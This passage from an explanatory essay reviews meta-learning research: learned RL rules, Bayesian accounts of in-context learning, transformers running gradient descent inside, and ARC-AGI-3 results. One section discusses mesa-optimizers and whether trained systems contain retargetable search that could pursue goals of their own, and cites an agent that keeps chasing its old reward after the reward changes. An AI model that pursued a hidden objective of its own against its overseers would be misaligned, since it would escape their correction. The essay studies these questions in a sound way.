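### Outside tests of Disco103

Disco103 had more mixed results in tests run after DeepMind released it. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested it on small diagnostic tasks. In DeepSea, where an agent must find a reward at the end of a long path, most Disco103 runs succeeded up to a depth of 12. A2C did equally well, as did DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action. In a version of the ball-catching game Catch that never restarts, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77. On a tracking task, Disco103 scored 0.73 and DQN 0.96.

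All 30 of Luo's runs of Disco103 on Pong stayed near the lowest possible score, even though the rule was trained on a standard set of 57 Atari games that includes Pong. The first layer of the agent's network had stopped responding to the test images, so the agent or its settings may be at fault. A discovered rule can apparently fail even on a game it was trained on if the agent using it is unsuitable.

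Disco103's training environments also contained no teammates that were learning at the same time. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. On a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead in short runs, but Disco103 was slightly ahead in runs eight times as long. In Overcooked, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and got in their way less often than MAPPO's did. The two systems differ in their networks and stored experience as well as their rules, so the rules alone may not explain these results.

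### GREMLIN's random games

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested whether meta-training needs human-designed games. It applied DiscoRL's method to sixteen environments made from random neural networks. Each state is a list of 32 numbers, and a random network computes the next state from the current one, the agent's choice among four actions, and sometimes noise. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent takes the action that a second random network selects, and the other half is a third network's score for the next state. Gaspard kept only environments in which a variant of DQN had learned to beat simple action patterns.

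The rule started from random weights and trained for 225 million agent steps. It closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN on four generated games left out of its training. The next table shows average scores on six human-designed tasks after each agent trained for 4 million steps. For the Atari games, the agents received the contents of the console's memory instead of images.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
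|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all six tasks, so some of what it learned from random games transfers. But it closed only a fifth to two thirds of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN, much less than on new generated games. It was also unreliable. On Space Invaders, three of its five agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than the untrained rule. With these small agents and unusual inputs, Disco103 barely learned Breakout, another of its training games.

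Gaspard ran the discovery process only once and did not test which features of the random games mattered. The games gave rewards at every step and ended after 128 steps, so the rule may have had little practice with delayed rewards. Gaspard also chose games that a variant of DQN could learn, which may have favored DQN in the comparison. Disco57 needed about 150 times as many steps to reach its best version as GREMLIN was trained for, though Disco57's agents had to learn from images. With more training, GREMLIN might therefore catch up with DQN, but it could also level off below it.

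### What gradient descent contributes

GREMLIN's untrained rule is a useful ablation because it keeps the agent and gradient descent but sets meaningless targets. An agent trained with this rule did no better than random play on the generated games, so gradient descent can't produce a competent agent without a useful rule.

This doesn't mean the generality was learned. A2C, a hand-designed rule, also works in many environments, and its short formula contains no knowledge of any of them. Discovered and hand-designed rules probably both work broadly largely because the rule handles rewards and predictions while gradient descent fits the agent's network to the particular environment.

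One of Luo's experiments supports this. When the reward changed sign partway through training, agents trained by Disco103 and agents trained by A2C both ended with nearly perfect scores. Agents therefore didn't need a learned rule to pursue a reversed reward here, which the recurrent learner failed to do in the heart-and-trap game.

Disco103 has a memory of its own that lasts from one agent update to the next, so it could adapt partly in its activations, as an in-context learner does. But its agents coped with the reversed reward just as well when Luo froze this memory, so changes to the agent's weights were enough. The memory did help with unfamiliar reward sizes. On Catch, the full rule worked with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times the normal size. With the memory reset to zero after every update, the rule failed on rewards well below the normal size.

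Other parts of a system can also make a rule look better than it is. After Luo reversed the actions in Catch, Disco103 recovered much better than DQN, but the advantage disappeared when both could store the same amount of past experience. DQN had been learning from a larger store, which kept more experience from before the change.

There is better evidence that learning what to predict improves performance. In the LPG experiments, Oh and colleagues also trained a version that learned only how to change the policy and used ordinary predictions of future reward. This version did much worse than LPG on the training environments and was not clearly better than A2C. They did not report its Atari scores, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the learned predictions also help with transfer.

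GROOVE provides the cleanest evidence that the learned part affects transfer. It has the same architecture as LPG and trains agents by the same gradient descent, differing only in the choice of meta-training levels. Its advantage over LPG on Atari must therefore come from what the outer loop learned on those levels.

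## What do the failures show about the procedure inside?

When a meta-trained network fails outside its training distribution, it is tempting to conclude that it never learned how to learn. But at least four explanations are possible:

- *Recall.* The network has no learning procedure. It finds the training task that best matches its input and reproduces the solution.
- *Narrow prior.* The network infers the task from data, but gives no probability to tasks outside the training range.
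- *Limited network.* The network learned a broader procedure, but its architecture can't carry that procedure out on unfamiliar inputs, or training stopped before it found weights that could.
- *Fixed objective.* The procedure works on new data, but only by one built-in criterion of success.

Several of these explanations can be true of the same network. The narrow prior deserves the closest look because perfectly successful meta-training would produce it.

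### A perfect learner with a narrow prior

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what a network does if it reaches the lowest possible meta-training loss. Suppose the outer loop draws a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$, and the task generates a sequence $\tau$. The network gives this sequence the probability $\pi(\tau)$, and its loss is $-\log\pi(\tau)$. On average, the loss is

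$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\pi(\tau),\qquad P(\tau)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)$$

which is lowest when $\pi=P$. The best prediction of the next item $x_t$ is then

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})$$

The predictor performs Bayesian inference. It weights every training task by its probability given the data so far (its posterior probability), with the meta-training distribution as the prior.

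Real networks can come very close to this ideal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, 2020) meta-trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks with known optimal solutions. The networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. The researchers also trained a translator between the two systems' memory states. Translating a network's states into the Bayesian agent's preserved the outputs very well. The reverse worked less well, probably because the networks kept irrelevant details. For example, the coin tosses heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave a Bayesian agent in the same state but may leave a network in different ones.

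*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) notes that earlier experiments found such near-optimal behavior in transformers too. According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), this behavior is possible only if some setting of the weights represents the optimal predictor and training reaches that setting.

Now consider a learner that has reached the optimum for functions $y=wx$ with slight noise, where the slope $w$ is uniform between −1 and 1. It receives examples from a function with slope 3. Its posterior is

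$$p(w\mid\text{data})\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j(y_j-wx_j)^2\Big)\quad\text{for }-1\le w\le 1$$

and zero everywhere else. The data favor the largest slope available, so the posterior piles up at 1. With noise of $\sigma=0.1$ and ten inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope under the posterior is about 0.9985. At $x=0.5$ the learner therefore predicts about 0.5, although the right answer is 1.5. More examples only push its estimate closer to 1.

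The learner combines the data with its prior correctly, but the prior excludes the truth. It is also very confident, even though its error is ten times the noise it expects. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes this as a general property of Bayes-optimal agents, which act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainty they faced.

Ortega and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit. After $t$ observations, the average loss exceeds that of a predictor that has the true task $\theta^*$ from the start by at most

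$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(\theta^*)}$$

This bound is infinite for a task with zero probability in training. Ortega and colleagues assume that the true task belongs to the training class, and they list generalization beyond that class as an open problem.

Recall is an extreme case of a narrow prior. Wurgaft and colleagues describe both the list method and the general method as Bayesian, with different priors. In the slope example, a prior limited to ten slopes would produce recall, while a prior covering every slope from −1 to 1 would produce real learning within that range.

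### What the narrow prior doesn't explain

The failures on steeper lines that Naim and colleagues found can be compared with this account in numbers. Their transformers trained on lines $a+bx$ with both coefficients between −1 and 1. An ideal learner with that prior, tiny noise and plenty of evenly spread examples would move each coefficient outside the range to the nearest edge. If the test range is $k$ times as wide, its mean squared error is

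$$\frac{4(k-1)^3}{9k}$$

| Coefficient range, relative to training | 2× | 3× | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner with the training prior | 0.22 | 1.19 | 5.69 | 32.4 |
| Transformer | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Always predicting 0 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

The transformer's errors are much larger than those of least squares, but smaller than those of an ideal learner that performs perfect inference under the training prior. So these errors alone don't show that the transformer failed to learn. The narrow prior also doesn't fully explain the transformer's behavior, since at twice the training range its error was less than a fifth of the ideal learner's.

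The transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on a cap of a sphere depart from the account more clearly, because they solved tasks that had zero probability under their training distribution. All the training weight vectors also had length 1, so an ideal learner would stretch every shorter vector to that length. Yet transformers trained on caps of about 45° or more made almost no errors on shorter vectors. Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior would produce this behavior. If the prior were chosen after the fact to fit the results, the account would no longer predict where a network will fail.

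Failures on unfamiliar inputs are the opposite case, because the ideal learner would succeed. In the linear regression experiments by Garg and colleagues, the inputs and weights both came from bell curves, which give every value some probability. When the inputs were tripled in size and the weights stayed in their usual range, perfect inference would still have found the right function, but the transformer did badly. A limited network explains this better than an ideal learner does. Such inputs were too rare in training to affect the loss much, and final normalization may also have limited the output.

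### Gradient descent inside small transformers

Looking inside a network can provide evidence that test scores can't. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer without exponentials can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on squared error. For a linear model with weights $W$ and $N$ examples, the step is

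$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Starting from $W=0$, the prediction for a new input $x$ becomes

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

An attention layer of this kind computes such a sum by multiplying the new input by each example input and using the results to weight the example outputs.

For the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the new input 4, the sum gives $30\eta$, which equals the right answer of 12 if $\eta=0.4$. With the same example inputs, this step size works for any slope. For instance, it correctly predicts −2 for the pairs (1, −0.5) and (2, −1). But if the example inputs double, giving the pairs (2, 6) and (4, 12), the slope is still 3 and the right answer is still 12, while the prediction rises to 48 because the step is now much too large.

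Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such a layer on random regression problems with ten examples each, and compared it with one gradient step using the best step size. The two had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-constructed ones left the loss unchanged, so the weights were similar too.

They also drew the inputs from wider or narrower ranges than in training, and rescaled the true weights. The trained layer and gradient descent got worse together. The layer has room for only one step, and meta-training has chosen the step size. A network can therefore fail on unfamiliar inputs while running a real learning algorithm. If the researchers had measured only the errors, they could easily have mistaken that algorithm for recall.

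Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. A five-layer version closely matched five steps of a variant that also transforms the inputs, with ten tuned numbers in total. Transformers with ordinary attention and normalization matched less closely. Theoretical work by Ahn and colleagues is consistent with this. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the main result of their paper, *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), as a proof that the optimal transformer in its setting performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient by a matrix.

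Some regression transformers work differently. When all the example outputs are five times as large, the prediction from one gradient step from zero is also five times as large. The predictions of Naim and colleagues' transformers grew more slowly than that, so those transformers weren't taking a single gradient step from zero.

### A learned optimizer that keeps its old objective

Those experiments trained networks directly on regression examples. A later paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each item was a list of numbers, computed by applying a linear rule to the previous item and adding noise. Every sequence had a new random rule.

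The transformers' first layer learned to combine each item with the one before it, which turns the sequence into input-output pairs. Later layers behaved like an optimizer that lowers

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

where $s_{t'}$ is an item in the sequence and $\Phi$ is the current estimate of the rule. The error of a seven-layer transformer fell with more context almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the researchers' hand-constructed optimizer. In a simplified six-layer network, they could replace the 3,200 weights in each attention head with 16 numbers and keep nearly the same performance.

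Von Oswald and colleagues call this a toy model of mesa-optimization, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. They also describe the algorithm as Bayesian inference under the correct prior. The gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts are compatible, since a network can use gradient descent to compute the answer that is best under that prior.

Their transfer test is the most informative part. Without further training, the transformers were given regression problems written as a sequence of alternating inputs and outputs. They improved with more examples, so the procedure worked on a kind of task absent from training. But they kept their training objective of predicting every item from the one before it. They therefore also used each output to predict the next, unrelated input, which added $n-1$ false pairs to every $n$ real ones. Ordinary least squares with the same false pairs included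 had a similar error curve.

Training a special separator token to mark the boundaries between examples removed much of the error. So a small change to the input can redirect part of the procedure, although here the researchers had to find that change by training the token on regression.

### Do language models learn this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to extending the gradient-descent account to language models, for several reasons:

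- Most of the earlier experiments trained transformers explicitly on in-context regression, while language models learn from ordinary text.
- At the size of LLaMa-7B, a language model from 2023, the hand-constructed solution would need more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer near-zero entries.
- Gradient descent on a whole batch ignores the order of the examples, but reordering the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answers.

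In their experiments, LLaMa-7B's in-context learning also behaved differently from actual training on the same examples. These are good reasons not to equate the two in language models, but they don't undermine the result for a single attention layer, where training itself found weights that matched the construction. The later work partly answers the first objection because it used next-item prediction, though its sequences were still far simpler than text.

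Stronger evidence from a language model concerns learning from rewards. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B make two left-or-right choices per episode, with points only after the second. They looked inside the model for the temporal-difference error

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

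Here $r$ is the reward, $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The error is large when outcomes are much better or worse than estimated. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use it to correct their estimates.

The model often found the best choices within 30 episodes, the first seven of which were random. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that uses the temporal-difference error, described its choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards. Demircan and colleagues looked for this error inside the model using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features. One feature's activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the error. When they switched that feature off, the model learned significantly worse and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching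 off an unrelated feature did not reduce the resemblance to Q-learning.

A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the signal, so the model may be computing something related but different. In a second task, the model predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent on a 5×5 grid. Four features had correlations of at least 0.75, and switching them off made the predictions much worse. The two results are good evidence against pure recall, because the model uses a signal that depends on the rewards in its prompt.

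The results are weaker evidence about whether the model can pursue any objective. The feature responded when the researchers changed the rewards partway through, but the prompt told the model to collect as many points as possible, so the goal stayed the same.

### No slot for another objective

Some people in AI alignment argue that gradient descent inside a transformer shouldn't count as search in the sense that matters to them. A program that can differentiate any function is different from one that computes a particular formula, even if that formula is a derivative. Von Oswald and colleagues' attention layer computes a particular formula, which is correct for squared error, and it has no input for specifying a different measure of error.

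Suppose three examples all have the input 1, with outputs 3, 3 and 9. The slope with the lowest squared error is 5, the average, while the slope with the lowest absolute error is 3, which ignores the outlier. A retargetable procedure could minimize either error on request. The attention layer can only step toward 5. Someone could build a similar layer for absolute error, but it would be a different network with its own fixed objective.

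Like least squares, the layer can still be retargeted in a weaker sense. Changing the labels changes what it fits, but not the criterion for a good fit, which its weights determine.

Defenders of the term "mesa-optimizer" reply that ordinary training also minimizes a fixed loss, and everyone calls that optimization. Critics answer that if a system needn't be able to change its objective, the term applies to every program, because any program maximizes some function chosen to fit its behavior. A network might also fall in between, switching among three measures of error depending on its prompt, and it isn't obvious how many measures it would have to accept to count as retargetable.

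This experiment is strong evidence that training can produce an iterative learning algorithm, but the critics seem right that it is not strong evidence that training can produce the general-purpose search Wentworth describes. It also provides little evidence about the most worrying kind of mesa-optimizer, one that pursues its own goals in the world, because fitting a line to a prompt doesn't involve such goals.

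### Will trained systems contain retargetable search?

Skeptics about retargetable search think trained systems will mostly rely on heuristics tuned to their training domains. Exhaustive search takes too much computation, since a network that can do $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on whatever proposed those plans. Giving such a system a new goal wouldn't help much if its proposals still suited the old one. If training always used the same goal, gradient descent would also tend to build in shortcuts for that goal. The skeptics also see retargetable search as a very specific guess about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it.

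Others, including Wentworth, reply that a system can search efficiently without listing every plan. Hard problems also break into subproblems, so a process that accepts many different goals is useful even to a system with only one final goal. People seem to work somewhat like this. An office manager can find emergency housing for a group one day and plan a conference the next, without years of practice at either. In unfamiliar domains, where nobody has collected examples of good solutions, a system has to plan its own experiments.

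The skeptics' strongest point is that a system could run a general search process on subproblems and still depend heavily on specialized knowledge to choose the subproblems and propose solutions. The two sides may therefore disagree less about whether search will be present than about whether changing the search's goal would redirect the whole system.

The evidence from meta-learning so far fits the skeptics' view somewhat better. Von Oswald and colleagues' transformers kept their old objective on a new kind of problem, and the recurrent learner in the heart-and-trap game kept collecting hearts after they began to reduce its score. But these networks were small, and their training never rewarded them for adopting a different objective, so even people who expect retargetable search wouldn't have expected it in these networks.

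### Experiments that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions, so an experimenter can often tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Fails on new tasks even inside the training range, and its answers match training tasks | Hold out tasks that lie between the training tasks |
| Narrow prior | Succeeds inside the range. Outside it, estimates settle near the edge, and more examples don't help | Widen the training range without changing the network, and check whether the edge moves |
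| Limited network | The failure depends on the architecture or on how well training worked, and can occur on familiar tasks with unusual inputs | Train the network directly on the failing cases, or to imitate a method that solves them |
| Fixed objective | Succeeds on new data but doesn't respond to a new criterion | Keep the data the same and change only the loss or reward |

Tests on held-out tasks show that many of the systems described so far, including the regression transformers that trained on enough tasks, don't succeed by recalling training tasks. But a system could still pass these tests with a simple rule that fits the whole task family, such as returning to the last rewarded square in Dark Room.

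When Naim and colleagues widened the training range, the failures moved to larger coefficients, as expected if the model had learned a narrow prior. But predictions also became less precise at the original scale. A wider prior alone can't explain that when there are enough examples to determine the line, so a limited network or insufficient training probably contributed.

Training a network to imitate a stronger algorithm can show whether the network was limited by its architecture or by the outer loop that trained it. Duan and colleagues' bandit agent did better after imitating the Gittins index, so the limit came from the outer loop, not the architecture.

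A fixed objective is harder to distinguish from a narrow prior if the reward never varied in training. A Bayes-optimal agent trained only on games where hearts earn points would assign zero probability to a game where collecting them loses points, so it would keep collecting them, just as an agent with a fixed objective would. The two explanations predict different behavior only if meta-training includes several rewards. An agent with a narrow prior should then switch among those rewards as evidence arrives, while an agent with a fixed objective should keep pursuing the same thing.

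## Would a broader range of training tasks produce general search?

If an agent has earned points only from hearts, nothing in its training has taught it that points could come from anything else. The obvious remedy is to vary the goals in meta-training, along with everything else, until narrow methods stop working. Some researchers expect enough variety to produce a general learner, perhaps one that can search for a way to reach any goal it receives. Others expect it to produce a learner that handles a larger set of tasks but still fails outside that set.

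### Why variety might be enough

Jeff Clune argued for broad training in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for "AI-generating algorithms." Hand-designed parts of machine learning systems have tended to give way to learned ones, so Clune proposed also learning the network's architecture, its learning algorithm and its training environments. If a program keeps inventing tasks slightly too hard for the learner, researchers don't have to decide in advance what a general learner should practice.

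A rough count of bits shows why variety could favor learning over memorizing. If the solution to one task takes $s$ bits to store, memorizing $M$ tasks takes $Ms$ bits. A learning procedure takes $L$ bits however many tasks there are, so it becomes cheaper once

$$M>\frac{L}{s}$$

With $L=1{,}000{,}000$ and $s=100$, this happens at 10,000 tasks. The image and regression experiments had thresholds of this kind, above which transformers stopped relying on a list of training tasks.

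Similarly, suppose the training tasks come from $F$ families, and each family needs a specialized learner that takes $\ell$ bits. A single general procedure of $G$ bits is shorter than all the specialized learners together once $F\ell>G$. Wentworth's prediction that varied training favors one compact search process in effect depends on $G$ being small enough to meet this condition.

### Why it might not be

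Most task generators increase $M$ and leave $F$ almost unchanged. For example, a program that generates a trillion mazes produces only one kind of task, and a good maze-solver requires fewer resources than a general planner.

Counting bits also ignores how well each method performs. A specialized learner needs fewer examples on its own family, so switching to a general one can raise the training loss, which counts for more as training continues, according to the formula by Wurgaft and colleagues. The outer loop also rewards only performance on the training families, however many there are. If all of them are deterministic, for example, the learner can safely assume during training that the same action always has the same effect, and it will have trouble in environments where this is false.

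Compute is another obstacle, because the outer loop has to run the inner loop on every task. Going once through 100,000 tasks of a million steps each takes $10^{11}$ steps. A more general learner needs even more compute, because it assumes less and so needs longer runs. VeLO's meta-training used a very large amount of compute, but its runs were still too short to prepare it for the longest training runs.

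### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) scaled up the RL² approach in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* by training an agent on a vast range of tasks. Their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that it sees through a first-person camera. Each task has its own landscape, objects, goal and rules. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. The landscapes, objects, goals and rules can combine into more than $10^{40}$ tasks. Because the goal changes from task to task, training also rewards the agent for pursuing different goals, unlike training on the heart-and-trap game.

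Each attempt at a task lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA trained with one to six attempts per task. Bauer and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, with up to 13 attempts at each. They measured its scores relative to those of a version trained further on the test tasks. AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks at its first attempt and on 72% at its thirteenth. At the 20th percentile, which reflects the harder tasks, its score rose from 0.04 to 0.61. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved over about as many attempts as human players did.

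Scaling helped in every direction they tried:

- Transformers with 6 million to 265 million weights did better the larger they were, especially when they had many attempts in which to adapt.
- A longer memory helped, even when the shorter one could already hold all the attempts.
- A larger pool of training tasks raised scores, and the larger of two models gained more from it.
- Simple tasks limited how much a larger model could improve.

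This supports the argument for variety, at least inside XLand, but success also depended on how the tasks were selected, which network was used and how it was trained. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than agents whose tasks were selected to be neither too easy nor too hard. The 265-million-weight transformer did worse than one with 23 million weights unless it first learned to imitate a smaller trained agent. A plain recurrent network did not learn to adapt at all.

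Bauer and colleagues ran all their tests in XLand. They made sure that no test task repeated a training task's combination of goal and rules, but even the hand-designed tasks used the same kinds of objects, goals and rules as the training tasks. These tests are at steps 1 and 2 of the transfer-distance scale. AdA did benefit from demonstrations, although nobody had trained it to learn from them. When a trained teacher controlled its body during the first attempt, AdA did better on later attempts than without the demonstration. Human demonstrations sometimes worked too, but they did not help it past the limits of its training tasks.

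### Random physics and random decision processes

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generates two-dimensional physics tasks from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. This format can express balancing a pole, walking, grasping and simple video games. After training on tens of millions of random levels, the agent solved some hand-designed levels on its first attempt. When trained further on a hard level, it often did much better than an agent that started from random weights, and it solved some levels the other agent never solved.

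The hand-designed levels are unlike most random ones, so they test more than generalization to new random levels. But they have the same goal, and all the tests used the same physics engine. Kinetix also provides little evidence about learned learning procedures. Its agent improved on hard levels because gradient descent changed its weights, so its earlier training mainly provided a good starting point.

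*OmniRL* (2025) tested its learner on tasks that did not come from its training generator. The training tasks were random decision processes, in which a program drew the probability of moving from each state to each other state and the reward for each move. They had no images, physics or layout that a person would recognize. After meta-training on hundreds of thousands of them, a sequence model with fixed weights learned in context to solve small tasks from Gymnasium, a standard collection of test environments. These included crossing a frozen lake and avoiding a cliff.

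*OmniRL* provides evidence of transfer to environments that people designed for other purposes. However, the environments had to be small, and continuous ones had to be divided into discrete states, to fit the format of the training tasks. The paper also reports the familiar trade-off that more varied training made the learner more general but slower to adapt.

### Random programs and invented tables

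One way to avoid choosing a family is to generate data with random computer programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They ran random programs on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and trained networks to predict the programs' outputs one symbol at a time. If coin tosses choose the bits of each program, an output that begins with $x$ has the probability

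$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

where $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$ and $|p|$ is its length in bits. This is Ray Solomonoff's simplicity-weighted prior. It gives short programs most of the weight, but it doesn't exclude any program.

A learner with this prior therefore avoids the failures of a narrow one. Suppose the data come from some computable source $\mu$ of complexity $K(\mu)$. Up to a constant, $M(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

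$$-\log_2 M(x)\le-\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu)$$

So the ideal learner's total loss is at most about $K(\mu)$ bits higher than that of a predictor that knows the source, however long the sequence is. This bound is finite for every computable source, unlike Ortega and colleagues' bound.

Real training falls far short of this ideal. A particular 40-bit program turns up about once in a trillion random programs, and a particular 100-bit program essentially never does. Programs also have to stop after a limited time, and the network has to find a usable approximation to a predictor that no computer can run exactly. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments, larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to separate tasks based on formal languages. These results are encouraging, but the tasks were small and involved only prediction. Everitt and colleagues showed that a preference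 for simplicity helps much less with search than with prediction.

TabPFN trained on data from a much narrower generator and has had more practical success. Its developers generated datasets by drawing random networks of cause and effect, passing noise through them, and choosing some of the resulting quantities as columns. The version in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) trained on the order of 100 million such tables. On real classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods after four hours of tuning.

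So training on synthetic data from a single generator can produce a learner that works on real data. But the designers knew what real tables look like and built features such as missing values, categories and irrelevant columns into the synthetic ones. They supplied much of the knowledge that the outer loop would otherwise have needed to discover. A comparable learner for another field would need a generator that suited that field equally well.

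### Games without instructions

Large language models have the broadest training of any current system. Their training text includes mathematics, program code, game guides and conversations, and many are then trained by reinforcement learning on a range of tasks. If variety in training produces general search, these models are the most likely to show it, but their results are hard to interpret because nobody outside the companies that train them knows exactly what the training contained.

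ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is one of the most demanding tests of whether such models can learn something new. At each step, an agent receives a 64×64 grid of colored cells and a set of legal actions, but it isn't given a list of objects, the rules or a goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the games, emphasizes that the agent has to work out for itself what counts as winning. The agent therefore has to explore, build a model of the game, choose a target and plan how to reach it.

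An agent's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it takes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, from a study of about 500 members of the public. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline, so an agent that wins by trying everything scores badly. People have solved all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

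The next table shows how quickly scores rose in 2026. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. The standard harness is the same for every model and lets the model carry written notes forward. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories. All the scores are for games that ARC Prize keeps off its public site.

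| Model | Month | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for the last three models come from a news report on the December results, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported a slightly lower standard score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists that model at 97.7%, presumably with an adapter.

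*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the previous year's competition, had earlier concluded that frontier models could reason only within what their training knowledge covered. Given these newer results, either the models now reason well beyond that knowledge, or the knowledge has grown to cover games like these.

### Learning, knowledge or setup?

The setup clearly matters. Three experiments used GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with the same weights.

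| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Hidden reasoning kept, old history summarized | 38.3% |
| Schema, a harness for building and testing a model of the game | 95.4% |

OpenAI ran the second experiment after noticing that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves when the record got too long, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. Its score overstates its performance, because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The difference is still huge, but part of the general method came from the people who designed the harness.

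The model matters too. With the same standard harness on the same hidden games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% two months later. Astra also did much of what Schema's instructions call for, without being given them. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact notation in its notes for objects, rules and planned moves.

Much of the performance must come from in-context learning, because the weights stay fixed during a game and scores fall sharply when the harness discards what the model has worked out so far. With reasoning effort set to "none," Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the adapter's better record of past moves probably explains most of the gap.

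The models may score low with the standard harness because it falls outside their training distribution. OpenAI says its models are trained with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes it is unfamiliar to them. ARC Prize accepts that the adapter fairly tests what a model can do with its own tools, but expects a truly general system to succeed with the standard harness too.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more open example, a competition entry that runs a compressed open-source language model without internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. However, one of the selected entries switched after six hours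 to weights from further reinforcement learning, so such training may have contributed.

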